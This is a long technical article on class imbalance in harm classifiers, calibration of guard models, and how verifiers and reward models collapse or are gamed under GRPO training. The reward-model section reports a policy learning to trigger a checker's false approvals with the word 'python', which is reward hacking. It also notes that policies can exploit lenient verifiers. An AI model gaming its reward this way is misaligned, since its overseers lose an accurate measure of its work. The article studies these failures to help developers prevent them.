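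The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses the same effect. Raising the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples from 1:1 to 2:1 made the classifier more permissive, so some borderline items changed from unsafe to safe. The formula predicts this, since halving the odds that an item is unsafe lowers a probability of 0.5 to 0.33. The team then trained pairs of models on different mixes and labelled an item "controversial" if the two disagreed. The report describes the model trained with extra safe examples as the stricter one, which contradicts its finding that such examples make a classifier more permissive, so the names are probably swapped.

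### How class weights wear off

The log-odds formula assumes that the model can't classify every training example correctly. Large networks often can, and class weights may then lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks answered "dog". By the end, the effect had vanished for most weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

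Class weights lose their effect during training because of the shape of log loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly with a large margin m, measured in logits, the loss on it is close to e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by 99 has the same effect as reducing m by 4.6. But if the network can separate the classes perfectly, it can always lower the loss by making its logits larger, and a reduction of 4.6 matters little when the margins are 50 or 100. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect. In the simplest case, a linear classifier ends up with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, and that boundary is the same whatever the weights.

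Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that weights stay effective with a loss that decays more slowly, such as 1/m. An example with a weight of 99 then needs a margin 99 times as large to have the same loss as an unweighted one, however large the margins grow. In their experiments, this loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted log loss. They also note that additive logit adjustment loses its effect, as weights do under log loss, unless the developer uses regularisation or stops training early.

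Regularisation is a less dependable fix. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty on the network's weights, which limits how large the logits can grow, partly restored the effect of importance weighting, but dropout did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect faded and that L2 helped on class-balanced photos, but L2 restored nothing when the classes were imbalanced. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, and they suggest undersampling as an alternative when data are plentiful.

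For fine-tuned language models, the problem arises mostly from training too long. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so class weights should still work in a run of normal length. If a weighted classifier flags plenty of messages after two epochs and almost none after fifty, stopping earlier is a better first response than doubling the weights.

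### Rebalancing only the last layer

If imbalance mainly shifts the final decision, we should be able to correct it without changing the rest of the network. Kang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), using photos of 1,000 kinds of object, with between 5 and 1,280 training images of each. They trained a network on the natural mix, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on class-balanced samples. The test set had equal numbers of each class.

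| Training method | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix throughout | 44.4% | 7.7% |
| Balanced sampling throughout | 45.1% | 15.5% |
| Gradual move from natural to balanced | 47.2% | 19.4% |
| Natural mix, then last layer rebalanced | 49.5% | 27.0% |

The network trained on the natural mix had learned features that distinguished the rare classes, but its last layer used them poorly. Retraining the whole network on balanced samples in the second stage gave only 46.3%. This supports a weaker form of the threshold objection, that ordinary training on log loss preserves the signal even if recovering it takes more than a single threshold. It doesn't rule out merged features under the heavy regularisation that Hong and Ling studied.

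*Prior2Posterior* (2024) applied a further correction for class shares to the retrained classifier, and its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 50.1% on the same kind of data and from 71.2% to 72.6% on photos of species. Balanced retraining had evidently left some bias behind. In *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data*, Behnia, Kini and colleagues (2023) found that after long training at an imbalance of 10 to 1, the last layer's weights for common classes were about 2.8 times as large as those for rare ones. Class weights and additive logit adjustment barely changed this, but rescaling the logits by class could equalise the weights. This remedy applies to classifiers with a separate output for each kind of harm, because a classifier with a single harmful-or-harmless logit has only one set of last-layer weights.

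Large pretrained models strengthen the case for changing little. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) finds that heavy fine-tuning hurts performance on imbalanced data. Logit adjustment assumes that rare examples look the same in training and in use, which a handful of training examples can't guarantee. For a harm classifier, one test that takes little compute is to freeze a language model that has already learned from the natural mix and retrain only its last layer with class weights. If the precision-recall area rises well above chance, the features were already usable and a chance-corrected loss would add little. If it stays near chance while a model trained from scratch on balanced data ranks well, the imbalance has damaged the features, and that is when changing the loss for the whole network is worth trying.

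## Restoring usable probabilities after training

Class weights, balanced data and chance-corrected losses change a classifier's scores, so a score of 0.9 no longer means a 90% chance of harm. The flags may still be good, but operators use probabilities for more than a single yes-or-no decision. How much of the scores' original meaning they can recover depends on the loss.

### What operators need probabilities for

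An operator can set a separate threshold for each policy based on how serious its errors are, such as 0.01 for credible threats and 0.20 for mild insults. These thresholds work as intended only if the scores are true probabilities.

Probabilities also help an operator decide which messages people should read. In the earlier stream of 100,000 messages, the groups had probabilities of 0.90, 0.40, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.0004. An operator might block the 600 messages at 0.90 automatically and send the next three groups, 4,800 messages in total, to reviewers. Adding up the probabilities for those 4,800 messages gives the number of harmful ones the reviewers can expect to find, about 425, before they start reading.

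Probabilities also make it possible to combine detectors. Suppose two detectors each give a message a 0.10 probability of being harmful when the base rate is 0.01. Each has raised the odds elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9. If their errors are independent within each class, the two increases multiply, giving combined odds of 121/99, or a probability of 0.55. A detector with inflated scores would dominate the combined odds.

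Finally, the probabilities need adjusting when prevalence changes. If the harmful share of the stream rises from 1% to 2%, the odds of harm roughly double for every message, as long as harmful messages still look the same. A probability of 0.30 becomes 0.46, and the adjustment requires no retraining.

### Which losses reward the true probability

A scoring rule is a loss on a stated probability. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, are both strictly proper. Chicco and colleagues point out that such rules reward calibration as well as the ability to tell the classes apart.

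Soft J is not a proper scoring rule. Let p be a message's true probability of harm and s the probability the model outputs. Because soft J is linear in s, the value of s that maximizes it is 1 when p is above the prevalence π and 0 when p is below it. At 1% prevalence, the best score is 1 for both a message with a 3% chance of harm and one with a 90% chance, so soft J does not train the network to output how likely harm is.

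Soft κ and soft MCC have the same defect, but their dividing lines are higher. κ's line is at 0.353, so the groups at 0.90 and 0.40 get a score of 1 and everything else gets 0.

Adding log loss prevents full saturation. With log loss plus w × (1 − J), the best score rises steadily with the true probability, so the distortion has an exact inverse:

p = π × [s(1 − π) + w·s(1 − s)] / [π(1 − π) + w·s(1 − s)]

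When w is 0.1 and π is 0.01, a score of 0.79 converts back to 0.30, the true share of harmful messages in the suspicious group. When w is 1, even a message with a 3% chance of being harmful scores about 0.53. If training uses κ instead of J, the conversion also depends on the network's final κ and flag rate, so it is easier to fit a correction to data.

A loss can emphasise particular thresholds and still be proper. Soft J averages over random thresholds while a miss always costs as much as 99 false alarms. Suppose instead that the costs move with the threshold, so that at threshold c a miss costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c. If the thresholds have density g, the slope of the expected loss is

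(s − p) × g(s)

This is zero at s = p, so the true probability is the best answer whatever the density. A uniform density gives half the Brier score.

Komisarenko's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, uses Beta distributions to develop losses for uncertain costs of this kind. It compares 63 losses on 99 cost measures. The Beta(25, 25) loss, which concentrates on costs near equality, was among the ten best on 53% of the measures, more often than any other. Those rankings came from pairs of image classes, not from rare harms. At a score of 0.01, the Beta(25, 25) density is practically zero, so a network stuck at the base rate would get no useful gradient. A density centred on the operator's own threshold, with some log loss added, would be a better candidate for a harm classifier, and the combined loss would still be proper because the sum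 of two proper losses is proper.

### Converting class-weighted scores

Class-weighted log loss is not proper either, but it distorts every score in a known way. Balanced weights multiply the odds of harm by (1 − π)/π, which is 99 at 1% prevalence. Dividing the odds by 99 gives

p = s / (s + 99(1 − s))

| Score under balanced weights | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
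| 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

Messages that the weighted model scores at 0.9 are therefore harmless eleven times out of twelve. Most of the useful range lies between 0.9 and 1, so rounding the scores loses important information. A score stored as 0.99 could correspond to any probability of harm from 0.40 to 0.67. Storing the logits instead of rounded scores avoids this loss.

### Repairing the scores

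The first repair below needs no held-out examples, and the last needs the most. Any repair that is fitted should use messages held out from training, with harmful messages at their natural prevalence. Fitting on a half-harmful sample would reintroduce the 4.6 shift. Labelling only some of the harmless messages is fine if each labelled one is weighted to represent those left out.

To undo the shift from balanced class weights or balanced resampling at 1% prevalence, the developer subtracts 4.6 from every logit. This requires only the weights and the prevalence, not held-out examples. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a plug-in correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and on data from a stroke trial, the uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated and the corrected ones were generally better.

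The formula assumes that the model's outputs reflect the whole shift, but those of flexible models often don't. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on data resampled to equal class sizes. They reported the calibration intercept, which is the constant needed to correct the average prediction when added to the logits. The table compares some of their results with the formula.

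| Model and outcome | Formula | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coronary disease | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Neural network, self-reported diabetes | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| XGBoost, undiagnosed diabetes | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Gradient boosting, death in intensive care | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

Logistic regression follows the formula almost exactly, and all four models stay close to it with undersampling. But the oversampled gradient-boosting model needed a correction of only 0.91, so subtracting the formula's 3.03 would have made its odds of death about eight times too low. A likely cause is that the model memorised the duplicated cases, much as class weights gradually lose their effect on large networks.

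The remaining shift is therefore worth estimating from held-out data, using logistic regression with the logit's coefficient fixed at 1. On the five-group stream, 100 harmful messages give this estimate a standard error of about 0.15, or 17% in the odds. At 1% prevalence, getting 100 harmful messages requires a sample of about 10,000.

**Platt scaling** fits a slope as well:

corrected logit = a + b × logit

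In Platt scaling, the constant a moves all the scores up or down, and a value of b below 1 pulls extreme scores toward the middle, so the method can correct both a wrong shift and overconfidence. With 100 harmful messages from the same stream, the standard errors are about 0.19 for a and 0.06 for b. One or two hundred harmful messages is a reasonable minimum, and most should not be obvious cases, because messages with extreme scores provide little information about the middle of the range.

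**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by one number, T. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. On the same stream, about 50 harmful messages are enough to estimate T to within 7%. Temperature scaling can't undo a shift in the logits, so the shift has to be removed first. For example, a model trained with balanced weights may give a score of 0.5 when it should be 0.01. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, which stays at 0 whatever T is.

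Temperature scaling suits focal loss well. Komisarenko shows that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss combined with a fixed calibration map that is close to temperature scaling. At γ = 3, the nearest temperature is 0.36, so dividing the logits by 0.36 restores most of the confidence that focal loss removed.

**Isotonic regression** makes no assumption about the shape of the distortion. It sorts messages by score and fits the best rising staircase, merging neighbouring steps wherever the observed share of harm would fall. Each step's probability is estimated only from the examples in that step. With 25 harmful messages in a step, the error in its estimated probability is about 20%, so ten such steps need 250 harmful messages, and more steps need more. With too few examples, the end steps often come out at exactly 0 or 1, and those scores can't be sensibly combined with another detector's.

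### Why repair can't bring back a lost ranking

All of these procedures keep the messages in the same order or create ties, and none can separate two messages with the same score. Chicco and colleagues also note that a monotone transformation of the scores does not change the area under the ROC curve.

The top four groups of the stream contain 5,400 messages, of which 965 are harmful. If soft J has pushed all of these messages to a score of 1, the best repair is to replace that score with 0.18. The new score is perfectly calibrated, but because all 5,400 messages share it, the operator can no longer block the 600 worst and send the others to reviewers. An operator who rates a miss as bad as 20 false alarms has to flag all 5,400. The resulting errors are as bad as 5,135 false alarms, instead of 3,840.

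Saturation is often only partial. When the probabilities all print as 1.00, the logits may still preserve the ranking, because soft J raises the logit faster for a group that is 90% harmful than for one that is 3% harmful, given the same starting score. In 32-bit arithmetic, the logistic function returns exactly 1 for logits above about 17, so developers should check the logits before concluding that the ranking is lost. If the logits are also tied, retraining the last layer on log loss may still recover the distinction from the features.

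### What miscalibration cost in clinical models

Medical researchers have measured these effects most thoroughly, because doctors act on stated risks. For *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues built logistic regression models of ovarian cancer from 3,369 patients, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. Balancing the training data left the area under the ROC curve at 0.79 to 0.80 but moved the calibration intercept from about 0.05 to between −1.3 and −1.5, so the models greatly overstated the risk.

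At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected models found only about 30% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to the prevalence raised recall to around 70%, similar to what balancing achieved. The balanced models did harm at higher thresholds. Referring patients with a predicted risk above 0.3 would have been worse than referring nobody, because the unnecessary referrals would have outweighed the benefit.

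In their simulations with a 1% event rate, the median intercept after balancing was −4.5 or lower, close to the −4.6 that the formula predicts. Re-estimating the constant brought it back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in a model with 24 predictors and, after undersampling, only about 25 events. Ordinary logistic regression often failed to converge in that case, and re-estimating the constant didn't fix the problem.

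Carriero, Luijken and colleagues extended the simulations to six algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024). With 2% events, balancing raised logistic regression's Brier score from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19. A model that always answers 0 also scores 0.02, so a score that low is little evidence of a good model. Balancing did improve how well support vector machines and random forests ranked cases at this event rate.

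Carriero and colleagues conclude that recalibration can't always repair miscalibrated probabilities. Their recalibration set the intercept to zero but left the slope unchanged, so the result is evidence against adjusting the intercept alone, not against Platt scaling, which also adjusts the slope. Even after this limited recalibration, the methods had comparable Brier scores.

Andersen and colleagues found the same pattern on ten real datasets with 605,842 patients. Resampling raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080 and lowered the median ROC area by 0.002 to 0.01. Undersampling improved the ranking in one case, a random forest predicting low blood sugar, raising the ROC area from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowering the precision-recall area from 0.22 to 0.19.

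Balancing did help decisions in one weather forecasting study. Pujol, Baggio and colleagues (2025) compared a loss built on J with a commonly used loss and its weighted variant in *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks*. They varied the event from the rarest 5% of rainfall totals to the rarest 0.1%, and only the balanced losses gave results that didn't depend on rarity. But they judged the forecasts by J, which depends only on the yes-or-no decisions, so their comparison doesn't show how much balancing worsened calibration. A forecaster who also wants probabilities has reason to prefer the weighted loss, because its distortion is easier to undo.

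### Calibration of existing guard models

Guard models are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Researchers usually measure their calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by the probability of the predicted label, then average the gap between that probability and the accuracy in each bin.

A low ECE can be misleading when harm is rare. If 1% of messages are harmful, a model that gives every message a 0.01 chance of harm is 99% confident and right 99% of the time, so its ECE is zero. If a model gives 1,000 messages in the stream a 0.6 chance of harm when the true chance is 0.2, those messages add less than one percentage point to the ECE. Comparing predicted and observed harm among higher-scoring messages is more informative.

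Guard models are poorly calibrated even on benchmarks with plenty of harmful items. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on twelve datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Most errors were overconfident. On prompts written to defeat safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

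Temperature scaling helped little when the temperature was fitted on different data. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the rest. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) when classifying prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's ECE when classifying responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

The same study also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the model a blank input and rescales the scores so that the blank is rated equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This is doubtful for a harm classifier, since a blank message is harmless. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method multiplied the odds of harm for every input by about 200. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation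 data. On mostly harmless traffic, the correction would wrongly push scores toward unsafe.

Fitting the temperature on similar data works much better. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, a sign of severe overconfidence. Fitting the temperature on half the items cut ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

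Temperature scaling changed no decisions, however. Llama-3.1-8B, which needed the temperature of 9.0, still flagged 85% of harmless items. At that temperature, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62, so the repair mostly moves scores toward 0.5, reflecting how poorly the model separates harmful from harmless items. A constant term, as in Platt scaling, would address its bias toward flagging more directly. The calibration also depends on the benchmark's even mix of harmful and harmless items. A calibrated 0.90 on Hu's items corresponds to 0.083 on a stream with 1% harm, if the items in each class are similar in both.

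Hu also measured how well a model's confidence can be used to choose cases for human review. Sending the least confident half of the items to reviewers cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, but its error rate was 24.7% after the same step, so good calibration does not guarantee that confidence will rank items usefully for review.

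*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its LLaDA-Guard model, which scores how well a text fits each class instead of generating a verdict, had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) in the comparison, 8.75%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence scores were less reliable.

Guards that reason before answering can saturate as completely as a guard trained on soft J would. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard, which gives a score without written reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. No temperature could have separated the reasoning guard's tied scores.

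## Reward models and verifiers

A model that grades other models' outputs can collapse in the same way, which then harms any model trained on its grades. But many reward models are trained on data with no majority class, so it is worth counting the labels before changing the training objective.

### Which reward models have a majority class

A reward model trained on pairs of answers usually has no majority class to collapse onto. If the developer shuffles the order of each pair, the first answer wins half the time, so π, the share of pairs in which it wins, is 0.5. The accuracy expected by chance is then 0.5 however often the model picks the first answer, and κ becomes (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5, or 2 × accuracy − 1. Informedness (J) always equals κ when the classes are balanced, so both measures only rescale accuracy here, and correcting for chance adds nothing.

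Many pairwise models can't give a constant verdict, because they score each answer separately and apply the logistic function to the difference. If such a model gives every answer the same score, it assigns each answer in a pair a probability of 0.5. A judge that reads both answers together could learn to always pick the first, but it would be right only half the time if the order of the answers is shuffled. Shuffling doesn't remove other shortcuts, such as preferring longer answers. Chance correction doesn't remove that preference either, because a model that prefers longer answers isn't giving a constant verdict.

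Models that grade an answer step by step have a majority class, since most steps in most answers are right. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge each sentence of answers to questions from Tencent's search engine. Annotators marked 86.86% of the 93,322 sentences as correct.

Verifiers that judge whole solutions often have a majority class too, but the class balance can change during training. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to judge its own solutions. About 10% of the solutions were correct early in training and about 45% late in training. With easier problems, "correct" could have become the more common label. A class weight fixed at the start of such a run soon becomes wrong, so the developer should recompute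 it from recent batches.

Ratings on an ordered scale, such as one to five, often cluster in one or two grades. The weighted kappa and squared-error losses described earlier apply directly to these ratings.

### J as the slope of the expected reward

Suppose a policy, the model that learns from the rewards, answers correctly with probability p. A verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it approves and 0 to the rest. If "correct" is the positive class, the expected reward has the same form as the violation rate that a judge reports in Collot and colleagues' argument:

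p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate = false positive rate + J × p

J is the slope of this line, so it determines how much the reward rises as the policy improves. A collapsed verifier has a J of 0, so it gives right and wrong answers the same average reward and provides no training signal about correctness. J is the same whether "correct" or "incorrect" is the positive class.

Classifiers A and B from the running example could each be used to train a chatbot, with a reward of 1 for each message the classifier doesn't flag. If 1% of the chatbot's messages are harmful, eliminating all of them raises the average reward by 0.009 with A (J = 0.90) and by 0.006 with B (J = 0.60).

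The ranking can change under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models with rewards. GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and gives each output an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the average removes the constant false positive rate. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that J describes the remaining signal exactly only if the method doesn't also divide by the standard deviation. If it does, a short calculation gives MCC instead. Let u be the share of outputs that the verifier approves. In a large group, the average advantage is J/√(u(1 − u)) higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones. With a perfect verifier, the difference is 1/√(p(1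 − p)). The ratio of the first difference to the second is the verifier's MCC. On inputs where 1% of the chatbot's outputs are harmful, classifier B therefore gives nearly twice the signal of classifier A (0.72 against 0.38), despite its lower J.

Gupta and Joshi also summarise an analysis of noisy verifiers by Rad and colleagues, which predicts that a policy improves at a rate proportional to J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Experiments on code generation with randomly flipped test results agreed with this, but J did not fully explain the results. At a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were approvals of faulty ones, compared with 20.8 without errors. If the training divided by the standard deviation, MCC may explain part of the gap, because when most programs are faulty,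 MCC is lower for the verifier that mostly errs by approving faulty programs.

Published error rates show that J varies between verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker in the survey rejected 10.4% of correct answers and approved no incorrect ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and approved 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of 0.50.

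A positive J doesn't guarantee that training will work. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

The formula also assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, but a policy can learn to trigger errors that depend on other features of the answer. In one experiment from the survey, the checker wrongly approved answers that contained "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A verifier can have a high J on outputs collected before training and a J near zero on what the policy later writes. Even without a trigger word, the share of wrong answers that one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew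 stronger. Developers should therefore keep measuring J on the policy's current outputs.

### What an accuracy reward teaches a verifier

Developers can train a verifier by reinforcement learning with only the correct verdicts, without written reasoning for it to imitate. The verifier writes several verdicts for each input and gets a reward of 1 for each one that matches the known label. Its expected reward is its accuracy, where each example contributes the probability of a correct verdict, as in a soft confusion matrix.

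A model that always gives the majority-class verdict receives an average reward equal to that class's share of the messages. In the running example, always answering "harmless" would therefore receive 0.99 per message, more than the 0.95 classifier A would receive.

Yang, Wang and colleagues work out how strong this incentive is. Let R be the share of solutions that are correct, P₁ the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and P₂ the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. They gave a reward of 0.7 for each correct verdict, so the expected reward is

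0.7 × [R × P₁ + (1 − R) × P₂]

J is P₁ + P₂ − 1. If the verifier becomes stricter without getting better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, P₂ can rise by as much as P₁ falls, which leaves J unchanged. The reward still rises, by 0.7 × (1 − 2R) times that amount, where R is the fraction of solutions that are correct. This multiplier was 0.56 early in training, when 10% of solutions were correct, and 0.07 later, when 45% were, so the incentive to reject everything was eight times as strong early on.

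An accuracy reward makes collapse a more serious risk than log loss does. Log loss pulls a constant score back to the base rate, but under an accuracy reward the best constant policy is to always give the majority verdict. Lowering a threshold after training may not help, because a verifier that writes "harmless" every time gives no score to threshold, unless its token probabilities still differ between messages and can be used instead.

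Rewarding each correct verdict by the inverse of its class's frequency removes the incentive. With rewards of 1/π on harmful messages and 1/(1 − π) on harmless ones, the expected reward is

recall + (1 − false positive rate) = 1 + J

Any constant verdict now earns 1 on average, classifier A earns 1.90 and a perfect verifier earns 2. Yang, Wang and colleagues used a rescaled version, with rewards of 0.35/R and 0.35/(1 − R). J suits reinforcement learning better than κ because it splits into a separate term for each example, which is also why it suits small batches.

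The rewards also set the verifier's threshold for approving an answer. If the reward is a for approving a correct answer and b for rejecting an incorrect one, approval has the higher expected reward when the probability that the answer is correct exceeds b/(a + b). Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this on balanced data. Rewards of 0.6 for approving correct solutions and 0.8 for rejecting incorrect ones, which put the threshold at 0.57, raised precision and lowered recall. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

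Weighting a verifier's rewards by inverse class frequency gives the same approval threshold as maximizing informedness (J). If a policy is right 10% of the time, its verifier should then approve any answer with more than a 10% chance of being correct. That threshold is lenient, and the policy might exploit false approvals, so a developer may want to increase the reward for correct rejections once the verifier reliably separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

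### How GRPO cancels the weights

In GRPO, putting class weights into the reward usually has no effect. All the verdicts in a group concern the same message, so they share one true label and one weight, w. Multiplying the rewards by w also multiplies their average and standard deviation by w:

(w × reward − w × average) / (w × standard deviation) = (reward − average) / standard deviation

Suppose a verifier writes eight verdicts on a harmful message and only one is right. With an unweighted reward of 1, the right verdict has an advantage of 2.65 and the seven wrong ones have −0.38. Raising the reward to 100 does not change these advantages.

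Each group then pushes the verifier toward the correct label with a strength that doesn't depend on how rare that label is. If the verifier answers "harmful" with probability c on every message, the average push on the logit of that answer is √(c(1 − c)) in a large group, upward for harmful messages and downward for harmless ones. At 1% prevalence, 99 groups push down for each one that pushes up, so the net push is always downward and c falls toward zero.

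A verifier that has collapsed onto "harmless" gets almost no gradient from harmful messages. When all eight verdicts sampled for a message agree, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero. If the verifier answers "harmful" 1% of the time, 92% of the groups for harmful messages contain no correct verdict. Giving harmful messages more weight can't help with those groups, because their advantages are still zero after weighting. The correction therefore has to be in place before the verifier collapses. Supervised training on some labelled verdicts first also helps by giving the verifier a reasonable chance of producing either answer.

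The developer can keep the weights by multiplying the advantages by them after the division. The developer can also skip the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, which makes the advantage w × (reward − average). Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch also works, because harmful and harmless messages then share it. Alternatively, the developer can drop the weights and fill each batch with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages.

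Weights in the reward can also keep their effect if a group mixes tasks with different weights. An unweighted bonus for correct formatting preserves a little of the effect too, but mostly by changing how much correctness counts relative to formatting. Calculating the advantages for a few groups by hand will show whether the weights have any effect.

### Experiments with known labels

*RL Tango* (2025) corrects for class imbalance in the advantage. The method alternates between training one language model to solve mathematics problems and training another to check the solutions step by step. Most of the early solutions were wrong, and under ordinary GRPO the verifier quickly collapsed to always answering "incorrect". To counter this, the researchers multiplied each normalised advantage by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in its class, smoothed across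 recent batches.

Because of the square root, this corrects the imbalance only partly. If 10% of solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as a wrong one, so the overall push toward "incorrect" falls from nine times the push toward "correct" to three times. That was evidently enough here, perhaps because the solver's improvement brought the classes closer to balance. At 1% prevalence, the same rule would leave a ratio of about ten to one, so a harm verifier would probably need a stronger correction. But weighting without the square root would make some advantages 99 times as large as others, which could destabilise training.

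The finished verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family, scored 32.6. The verifier avoided collapse, but this comparison covers the whole training method and doesn't isolate the effect of the reweighting.

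Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and it soon answered "False" to nearly everything. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers fixed this. Their training setup already left out the division by the standard deviation, so removing that division is not enough to prevent collapse without also weighting the rewards or balancing the batches.

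The finished verifier, Mirror-Verifier, helped select among 16 candidate solutions to each problem by weighting their votes. Each solution's vote counted for 0.15 plus the share of 16 written critiques that approved it. For a solver with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy over five benchmarks was 55.7% with plain majority voting, 55.5% with the verifier before reinforcement learning and 58.2% with the finished one. A verifier that always answered "False" would have given every vote the same weight of 0.15, which is equivalent to plain majority voting.

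Yang, Guo and colleagues also let the system decline to answer when the verifier's approval was low. They scored it +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A collapsed verifier would decline every problem and score 0. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, every system they tested scored below zero, so a collapsed verifier would have beaten them all. But over all five benchmarks, Mirror-Verifier scored 32.7 with the smaller solver. Anyone who uses such a score should also report the share of problems declined.

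Only Yang, Wang and colleagues directly compared weighted rewards with balanced data. They tested Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so informedness (J) equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

| Training data for verdicts | Accuracy of verdicts | J | Accuracy in solving problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 74.9% | 0.50 | 57.3% |
| Random sample, inverse-frequency rewards | 77.4% | 0.55 | 58.0% |
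| One right and one wrong solution per problem | 78.6% | 0.57 | 59.3% |

The weights probably had an effect because the researchers put solutions and verdicts into the same group before normalising, so rewards within a group could have different weights. Balancing the data worked slightly better than weighting, but that method also dropped every problem whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from choosing problems of suitable difficulty.

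*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measurement of a partial collapse. The researchers trained a small language model to reason about hospital discharge summaries and predict which patients would be readmitted. The actual readmission rate was 22%. They first fine-tuned the model on balanced examples, then used GRPO with a quota for each class in every batch. They also discarded groups in which all the answers were right or all were wrong, since these give no gradient.

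Without the quotas, macro-F1 fell from 0.652 to 0.586, below the 0.620 that the model had reached before reinforcement learning. It predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. The published scores allow a rough reconstruction for the 1,000 test patients:

| | With class quotas | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions found, of 220 | 87 | 40 |
| False alarms | 88 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.80 |
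| J | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| κ | 0.31 | 0.21 |

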